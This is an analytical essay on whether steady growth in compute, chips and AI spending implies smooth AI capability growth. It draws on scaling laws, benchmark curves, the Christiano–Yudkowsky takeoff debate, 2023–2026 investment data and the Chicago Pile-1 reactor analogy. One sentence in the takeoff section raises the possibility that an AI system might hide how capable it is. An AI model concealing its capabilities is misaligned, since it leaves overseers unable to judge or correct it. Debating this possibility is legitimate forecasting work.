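# Do smooth trends in compute and investment make AI capability grow smoothly?

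## The argument from smooth inputs to smooth capability

Companies build AI systems from computing power, data, researchers' work and the money that pays for them. These inputs have grown for years along fairly steady exponential trends. Many forecasters infer that capability must grow steadily too, so that knowing how many chips a developer will have next year is enough to predict roughly how good its next system will be. Critics accept the trends but object that a small increase in inputs may sometimes greatly change what a system can do or what it is useful for, so steady spending can produce abrupt results.

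A developer who expects AI capability to jump suddenly needs to prepare differently from one who expects it to grow gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's move from the first view to the second. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to arrive in a "discontinuous moment" when systems went from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. A developer who believes this has little to practice on and can only treat its current, weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems.

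### Inputs and yardsticks

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system, or the chips that supply them. Because it grows exponentially, researchers measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The largest share of compute has traditionally gone to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training then adjusts the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

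During pretraining, developers track the loss, the model's average prediction error. It falls predictably as compute grows, and researchers call the formulas they fit to this decline scaling laws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for safe development, describes the best-known early result. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a smooth power law relating loss to compute, data and model size, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion.

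Nobody buys a model for its loss, though. People care about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests it, and about usefulness, the practical or economic value they get from that capability. Benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure capability, but any one benchmark covers a narrow range. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. To compare models across a longer span, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and looked for the values that best satisfied

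score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a current version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A system that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its capability would still be finite.

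### The premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. The inputs to AI, x, grow smoothly over time.
2. Capability is a function of the inputs, f(x).
3. The function f has no steep places.
4. Therefore capability grows smoothly over time.

Data on budgets and chip shipments can settle the first premise. The second is close to trivial if x includes everything that goes into a system, but then x has to include ideas, which do not come in units that grow 5% a month. The more complete the list of inputs, the less obvious it is that everything on it grows smoothly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, offers one way out in *An Alien Mind*. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and observes that progress on them tends to go with access to compute. If so, compute can stand in for the whole list over several years. He is more guarded about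 the short run, where large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

The third premise carries most of the weight. Write capability over time as C(t) = f(x(t)). By the chain rule of calculus its speed is

dC/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt,

the steepness of f at the current level of inputs, multiplied by the speed of the inputs. If the inputs advance at a constant pace, the second factor never changes, and every speeding up or slowing down of capability comes from the first. A smooth x does nothing to keep f′ small.

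*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) clarifies how much premise 3 requires. The paper writes the time horizon as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, and initially assumes only that F is differentiable. The growth rate of Y is then the sum of the growth rates of C and A, multiplied by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which Y rises when compute rises by 1%. Steady exponential growth in the inputs produces steady exponential growth in Y only if this elasticity stays constant, which requires F to be a power law. Many smooth functions, such as the logistic curve, are not power laws.

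### A worked example

Suppose that log compute rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is a fivefold increase, and that success on some task follows a logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))).

The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal a(x − x₀), where x is log compute, x₀ is the value of x at which the system succeeds half the time, and a is the slope per order of magnitude. The log-odds therefore rise linearly with x. They are −2.197 at 10% success and +2.197 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/a orders of magnitude of compute.

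| | Gentle slope (a = 2) | Steep slope (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% | 2.2 orders of magnitude (about 157-fold) | 0.44 orders of magnitude (about 2.75-fold) |
| Time needed | 3.1 years | 7.5 months |
| Largest gain from one year's growth in compute | from 33% to 67% | from 3% to 97% |

Compute grows at the same rate in both columns, and neither curve has a break. But a customer who needs 90% reliability would have ample warning as the first system improved over three years, while the second could go from useless to dependable between spring and winter. If developers released a model only once a year, the customer might never see the middle of the steep curve.

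Real benchmarks also differ in this way, though less drastically. Two of the tests in the ECI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rose by a steady ten points a year, this would take three and a half years on WeirdML and about sixteen months on ARC-AGI.

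Ho and colleagues explain that the slope reflects how widely the problems on a benchmark vary in difficulty. Scores rise gradually on a test with easy, middling and very hard problems, and abruptly on one whose problems are all about equally hard. An average over many tasks can therefore rise gradually even when every task in it has a steep curve, provided the steep parts fall at different levels of compute. A gradually rising average is good evidence about general capability but poor evidence about one particular skill, and sometimes a buyer or an attacker is waiting for a single skill.

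### Evidence that the slope is gentle

Google DeepMind gives the fullest recent defense of premise 3, which it calls "approximate continuity." It assumes that general AI capabilities scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It deliberately assumes nothing about calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort would rise sharply, and capability could jump from one month to the next while staying on trend relative to the inputs. Premise 3 would then still hold even though premise 1 had failed.

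Google DeepMind's safety plan can also tolerate sudden gains if they are rare, stay within a narrow skill, and do not take a model from complete inability to reliable performance in one step. The steep column of the table would violate the last condition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore relies on evidence that such jumps are uncommon, and on a reason to expect them to be.

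When thousands of people work to improve one quantity, they split the work into subproblems, and a breakthrough in one of them has only a small effect on the total. Some subproblems complement each other, so solving one leaves the rest as bottlenecks. Others can substitute for each other, so the total is a sum of many partly independent contributions, whose ups and downs tend to cancel. This argument seems right for a mature field with many parts. It is weaker when only one bottleneck remains, because solving it lets the earlier progress on all the other parts take effect.

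Google DeepMind cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that scores on broad benchmarks could be predicted to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Twenty points can be the difference between a tool that people try and one they rely on. In the same year, Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error over 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Both results concern averages, and performance on single tasks is less predictable.

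Whitfill and colleagues add a test with algorithms held nearly fixed. They took two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute, and plotted time horizon (mostly inferred from benchmark scores) against compute on logarithmic axes. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation over roughly four orders of magnitude. The trend bent downward somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The researchers do not call the test decisive, because it covers only two families. Their main argument for a power law is that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the function relating them must have had a constant elasticity. This is a fair inference about those six years, but it takes as given the smooth growth in capability that premise 3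 is supposed to predict.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models, those that set a new record at release, rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the original version of their scale. Their procedure doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force the trend to be linear over time.

The choice of scale still matters a good deal. The same paper converts capability into time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), so equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines capability as the exponential of the ECI. It uses a regression of ECI on log compute with a slope of roughly 6.5, so under its definition, 1% more effective compute goes with about 6.5% more capability. Depending on the scale, the same benchmark results give a straight line, a rapid exponential or a steep power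 law. All three are smooth, but the results don't establish which scale usefulness follows.

### What counts as a jump

If every quantity looks smooth on some scale, the word "discontinuity" needs a definition that does not depend on how a graph looks. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred or more "large". It reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, as opposed to stray points in noisy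 data.

On this definition, a steady exponential never counts as a discontinuity, however fast it is, because each new value matches the past trend. But the definition leaves room for judgment about what the past trend is. If a developer released one model a year, success rates on the steep task from the table might run 0.003%, 3% and 97%. Extending the first two values in a straight line makes the last step worth 32 years of progress, a discontinuity of 31 years. There is no discontinuity if the trend is taken to be exponential, since the first step multiplied success about a thousandfold and the second only 33-fold. AI Impacts leans toward exponentials in ambiguous cases. However, a test with a few hundred problems would have recorded the first value as zero, and an exponential can't start from zero. AI Impacts treats the first step up from zero as a separate phenomenon and leaves it out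 of its count of discontinuities.

Within those limits, big jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports around five verified cases in which a single advance brought more than ten years' progress on a measure people naturally care about. That investigation was unfinished, and a longer search found several jumps of more than a century's progress. The researchers looked for technologies reputed to have advanced suddenly, so their count probably overstates how often jumps happen. AI Impacts also reviewed the usual reasons for thinking AGI will be an exception and found them unconvincing, but left the question open.

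A simple simulation in *Modelling Continuous Progress* shows that progress can be fast without being discontinuous. A system can put some share of its intelligence into improving itself, and that share follows a logistic curve as the system gets smarter. One parameter sets how steep the curve is, from flat to a sudden step, and another sets how powerful self-improvement is once it gets going. When self-improvement is strong, a gentle curve and a step lead to equally explosive growth, but the growth leading up to it differs. Under one gentle setting, scaled so that the world economy starts with a doubling time of about 23 years, output doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one. Under the step, it doubled twice at the old pace and then in about a year. The author arrived at these settings on the second try and calls the scaling to the real economy irresponsible, so the simulation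 only illustrates the distinction and gives no evidence about which curve is the true one.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The doubling times in that simulation come from a dispute over "takeoff," the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden takeoff since 2008, replied at length in 2021. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out both sides.

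Christiano argues mainly that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. If someone can build a remarkable machine this year, someone could probably have built a less remarkable one last year, and a less remarkable version of a transformative machine would already have changed a lot. From this he derived the testable prediction that world output, which now takes around 25 years to double, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He is moderately confident in this view and has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

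Passing Christiano's test would not make the change feel gradual. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human labor completely and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of the human level. The economy slightly more than doubles over those four years, once ordinary growth is included, so it passes the test. Yet AI's share of world production rises from about 1% to three quarters in five years.

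Yudkowsky's reply strikes at the link between technology and consequences. He grants that there will always be some quantity that rose smoothly, and that historians will find it afterward. He doubts that it will be a quantity anyone was watching, or one that people cared about at the time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The underlying rate never changed. For Yudkowsky, a precursor with nearly all the ideas need not have a tenth of the effect, and he points out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. (His better-known analogies are nuclear energy and the human brain.)

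He has narrower objections to the output test. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and a system with plans of its own might hide how capable it is. In both cases, output would stay flat while capability rose. These are good reasons to distrust economic output as a measure of capability, but they do little to weaken Christiano's underlying claim about capability and what it makes possible.

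Christiano answers the main objection by arguing that developers aim at usefulness. Small changes tend to have large effects where nobody has been trying to get those effects, as when a firm with excellent products and no sales department hires a salesperson. AI companies compete hard to make their systems useful, so they should already have made any easy change that makes a product ten times better. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, agreeing that people optimize for generality in AI, whereas evolution did not. He still expects a sudden takeoff, mainly because he thinks AI will come to improve itself.

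The answer from competition is convincing for abilities that developers can measure and sell, but companies cannot aim equally well at every ability. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. An ability that no one is measuring can arrive as a by-product of training for something else. Christiano's reason for expecting a useful, slightly worse version beforehand is much weaker for such an ability.

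## The surge in AI spending after ChatGPT

The argument's first premise is that the inputs to AI grow smoothly. But companies base their spending on AI partly on what it can already do. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. If capability rose steeply, investors would notice, and the inputs might then depart from their trend too. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is a good test, because the buying that followed is visible in chip sales.

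### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates a growth rate for each of the main inputs. The first four rows below come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and its data on the largest sites. The last row comes from its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Capital spending, or capex, is what companies pay for buildings and equipment.

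| Input | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× a year | since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year, after about 6× in 2023 | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | since 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data center | doubles every 7 months (3.3× a year) | since August 2024 |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7× a year | since GPT-4 (March 2023) |

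If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times more performance than the year before, the computing power that companies buy should grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the second row. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and things unrelated to AI.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales, because developers have put a larger share of the world's chips into their largest training runs and made those runs longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year from 2019 to 2025, about half from using more chips and half from better chips. Training compute has outgrown the power of these supercomputers by roughly a factor of two a year, and longer runs cannot make up the difference forever. If a three-month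 run doubled in length every year, it would take four years after the fourth doubling.

### Changes of trend in 2010 and 2023

Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as chips improved. Then deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to work well enough that researchers increased their budgets too. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months.

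Growth need not have looked unusual in any single month of 2010. But one year of the new growth equaled about four years of the old, so the error in any forecast based on the old trend kept compounding. Extrapolating a two-year doubling time from 2010 to 2020 would have predicted 32 times as much compute, while the actual rate gives more than a million times as much. A change in the growth rate can therefore make a long forecast less accurate than a sudden jump does, although AI Impacts' measure is designed to find jumps.

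Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Performance per dollar was about the same at the end of the year as at the beginning, so the computing power sold also rose about fourfold in three quarters, a rate of roughly six times a year. Growth then settled at 2.5 times a year.

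Nvidia's H100 chip also contributed to the surge. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had started shipping the H100 by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The H100 was much more powerful than its predecessor, the A100, and some customers would have bought it even without ChatGPT. But it offered only about 27% more performance per dollar, which gave customers little reason to quadruple their spending. Epoch AI notes in its account of Nvidia's sales that there was reportedly a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023, so demand probably rose even more sharply than sales did.

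At 2.5-fold a year, the sixfold growth in 2023 would have taken almost two years, so 2023 brought about one extra year's worth of progress. AI Impacts would measure the jump against the growth rate before the break, which is hard to estimate because data on chip sales are sparse before 2023. If sales had been growing by only 50% a year, the jump would have been worth about three and a half extra years. Either way, it falls well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" discontinuity. This is partly because the normal trend is so steep that ten extra years of progress would require an extraordinarily large jump.

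Total capital spending at the largest cloud companies hardly changed in 2023, the year of the surge. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022 and $154 billion for 2023. Nvidia's data center revenue, however, rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the year after. The cloud companies were not Nvidia's only customers, but the most likely explanation is that they bought AI chips with money they would otherwise have spent on something else. Total investment in 2023 therefore did not reflect the most abrupt change in AI inputs in more than a decade. The cloud companies' total spending rose sharply only in 2024, to $241 billion, and reached $416 billion in 2025.

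### From a demonstration to a working data center

After ChatGPT's release, chip buyers responded to what ChatGPT had demonstrated and to what they thought it would be worth, without waiting for the revenue to come in. They spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023. OpenAI's revenue did grow quickly, from $28 million in 2022 to a rate of $1 billion a year at some point in 2023, according to You and Bye. But at the end of 2023, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a combined revenue of only $2.1 billion a year.

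Anthropic's expansion shows how funding can come before revenue. In November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The largest portion of the debt, which has this protection, pays 5.75% interest. Investors also bought a riskier portion without this protection, which pays 8.5%.

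The financial steps can take weeks or months, and they depend on expectations, which can change faster than sales do. The physical steps are slower. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers make the main parts of a chip weeks or months before the finished chip is sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing them after delivery took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by late that year. The wait is far longer if the data center hasn't been built. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build.

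OpenAI's own growth shows how the delays added up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 0.6 at the end of 2024, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, its compute grew faster than its power capacity, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. (Epoch converts other chips to H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second.) More than three quarters of the compute OpenAI had three years after the launch had been added in the last year.

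### Why construction smooths the response

Because data centers take a long and variable time to build, a sudden jump in orders raises capacity gradually. Suppose that orders double overnight and that sites take between 18 and 30 months to finish. The rate at which new sites open stays the same for the first 18 months, then climbs to twice its old level over the following year. If buyers panicked briefly and orders returned to normal quickly enough, there might be no visible effect on capacity.

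Shortages spread the response out further. A gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but even a company with the money cannot buy everything at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in chip production in 2025, neither of them the processors themselves. They were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Sites also need permits, transformers and a large connection to the electricity grid. Few places have all of these, so Anthropic's partners are building at five sites at once. Lenders also spread out the spending, because they plan to release the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

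Early 2026 is a useful comparison with 2023. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves, reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, but the five cloud companies' capital spending stayed almost exactly on the old trend. In February, Epoch AI projected that they would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. The companies had planned most of that spending long before, so they could hardly have adjusted it in time.

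Construction had kept the total supply of compute close to its trend, but it did not determine who would get the chips, and demand pushed up prices. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis found that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. In a rough comparison, Epoch's researchers estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold.

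### Moving chips that already exist

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Suppose a lab has 10% of the world's AI compute, or 10 units out of 100. If the total grows to 250 units and the lab's share rises to 40%, the lab then has 100 units. Its compute has grown tenfold, while the world total has grown only 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of four comes from the lab's larger share, which doesn't require chips to be produced any faster.

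A lot of existing AI compute could still be shifted to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 10% to 15%. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and ordinary cloud customers' work. Google owned around a quarter of the world total, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of that. If Google gave DeepMind all of its chips, DeepMind's compute would more than double without Google buying any more. But Google would have to cut off its paying cloud customers to do this, so a smaller shift seems more likely.

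Anthropic did make a sudden move of this kind in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of somewhat more than a million at the end of 2025, so the contract increased its compute by up to 30%. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, then reached nearly $10 billion in the third. This spending grew about fourfold a year on average from 2023 to 2026, but in 2026 it more than tripled in six months. Anthropic's compute grew less than its spending, because rents had gone up and it may have paid xAI a premium.

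A lab can also shift its existing compute from serving customers to training, or from pretraining to post-training. Someone who tracks only chip sales may not see these changes.

The tenfold increase in the example departs less from the trend than it seems. At the fourfold annual growth that OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025, a lab would reach ten times its compute in about 20 months anyway, so a lab that got there in one year would be only about eight months ahead. But on the steep curve in the earlier worked example, a tenfold increase would be more than enough to take a system from 10% to 90% success.

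Reallocation also has a limit. A lab that has increased its share of the world's compute from 10% to 40% cannot quadruple it again, because 100% would be only 2.5 times its current share.

### How growth could slow down

Growth in the world's total supply of compute may soon limit the industry's leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple case from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which their growth has to slow toward that of total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI is by then dramatically speeding up economic growth,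 and perhaps its own development.

Money could run short sooner. The five large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations by about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already did, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Amazon was close by the first quarter of 2026. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow, what remains of operating cash after capital spending, had fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier.

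A company can keep building after it reaches this point. All five companies were still profitable and could borrow or sell shares. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon had sold bonds. But a company that used to pay for data centers out of its own earnings now needs outside investors to stay confident, which makes the trend in spending easier to break.

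The analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collected expect the 70% growth trend to break fairly soon. They forecast that the cloud companies' capital spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level through 2030. If the trend continued, spending would pass $2 trillion in 2028. Analysts have been too cautious before. TNW reported that their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, while Epoch's simple extrapolation had already given $770 billion in February. Spending has outpaced expert forecasts for three years, but the trend could still break, since each further year of it requires a larger sum.

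If spending leveled off, compute would keep growing, but noticeably more slowly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old. If companies then spent the same amount every year and chips kept improving at 49% a year, the stock would double in the first year and grow by about 74% in the second. Epoch AI makes the same general point and adds that companies can still train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

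Revenue is harder to predict than either chips or construction. In an amended filing for its planned public offering, Anthropic disclosed $16.96 billion in unaudited revenue for the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, 2026). Revenue had roughly doubled in the second quarter, then grew about 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

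The same filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for compute. These commitments make Anthropic's compute steadier in the short run, because suppliers will keep building and delivering even if sales disappoint for a few quarters. They also make a longer slump in sales more damaging. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom and Google would have to absorb some of the losses they have agreed to cover, and lenders would be more cautious about financing the next data center. OpenAI is under some pressure too. According to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, and it cut prices on two models after corporate customers moved some work to cheaper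 Chinese ones.

### What "smooth" means for each input

Since 2023, capital spending at the big cloud companies has grown so smoothly that a simple exponential predicts a quarter's total to within 1%. Spending was flat the year before, which shows that such a trend can begin abruptly.

The computing power of the chips sold follows its trend closely over a year or more, but less closely from quarter to quarter. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because Broadcom switched to a more powerful model. Growth in total sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests that it may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The upper end of a typical sales estimate is about twice the lower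 end, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a modest deviation from the trend could be an error in the data.

Performance per dollar rises smoothly only when measured over several years. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average of 49% a year describes neither period. Over two decades, the trend is fairly regular. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 to 1.67 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, depending on the number format. Memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so jobs that depend on moving data gained much less.

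The size of the largest data center grows in steps because operators switch on whole buildings at a time. The record rose from the equivalent of 490,000 H100s to 690,000 in less than a month in early 2026. Colossus 2 has since reached 1.5 million. The construction plans Epoch AI had collected by June would bring the record to 2 million in October 2027 and 3.5 million six weeks later.

The estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year comes from a trend line fitted to individual training runs over about six years. According to this fit, training runs have become about 10,000 times larger since 2020, but it cannot show whether growth was steady in any particular year. Public data on the largest private models have also been limited since early 2025.

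A single developer's compute is the least predictable of these quantities. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, but that pattern is based on three year-end figures. Anthropic's compute can rise by the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s on the day a lease takes effect.

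## A nuclear reactor and the human brain as examples of thresholds

Critics of the third premise, that capability never rises steeply as inputs grow, rely mostly on two examples from outside AI. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until one more layer made the pile the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor. The second example is the human brain, which is only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans have travelled to the moon.

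### Chicago Pile-1

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. In a small pile, so many neutrons escape through the surface that k is below 1 and every chain of fissions dies out. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so each added layer raises k a little.

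Fermi (1952) reports in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the pile reached k = 1 at about the 56th layer. His team added a 57th layer and stopped. With all the strips of cadmium (a metal that absorbs neutrons) out of the pile, k was about 1.0006.

The output rises far less gently than k does. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these act as a steady source, S. They lead to kS further neutrons, which lead to k²S, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

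N = S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k).

In *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second yields 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. Halving the distance between k and 1 always doubles the output, so equal steps in k add more output as k approaches 1. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds less than one neutron for each neutron from the source, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. At k = 1 the sum has no finite value, and above 1 the reaction grows until something stops it.

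The reaction need not grow quickly, though. A small percentage of the neutrons emerge with a delay, and when k is very close to 1 the reaction can't grow without them, so it grows slowly. Fermi found that the intensity doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium out. With one control strip a centimeter from its critical position, the intensity took hours to change much. There was a second threshold at a slightly higher k. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adding another 0.65% to k would have made the pile explode, because the reaction would no longer have needed the delayed neutrons.

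### How Fermi's team predicted the critical layer

During construction, the team left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile every night and measured the foil's radioactivity in the morning. The reading, A, tracked the number of neutrons. Fermi's report lists A and R²/A, where R is the effective radius of the pile in centimeters.

| Layers | Foil reading, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
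|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The foil readings alone are a poor basis for forecasting. An exponential fitted to the readings at layers 45 and 51 gives about 7,900 at layer 54 and about 14,000 at layer 57. The first forecast is too low by a third, and the second fails to predict the chain reaction. No single reading marks the critical point, because the readings keep climbing faster.

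The inverse of the neutron count is much easier to extrapolate, because 1/N = (1 − k)/S falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when k reaches 1. The team also had to correct for the pile's growing size. Smyth explains this correction in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. If the materials were only just good enough for an infinitely large pile to become critical, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

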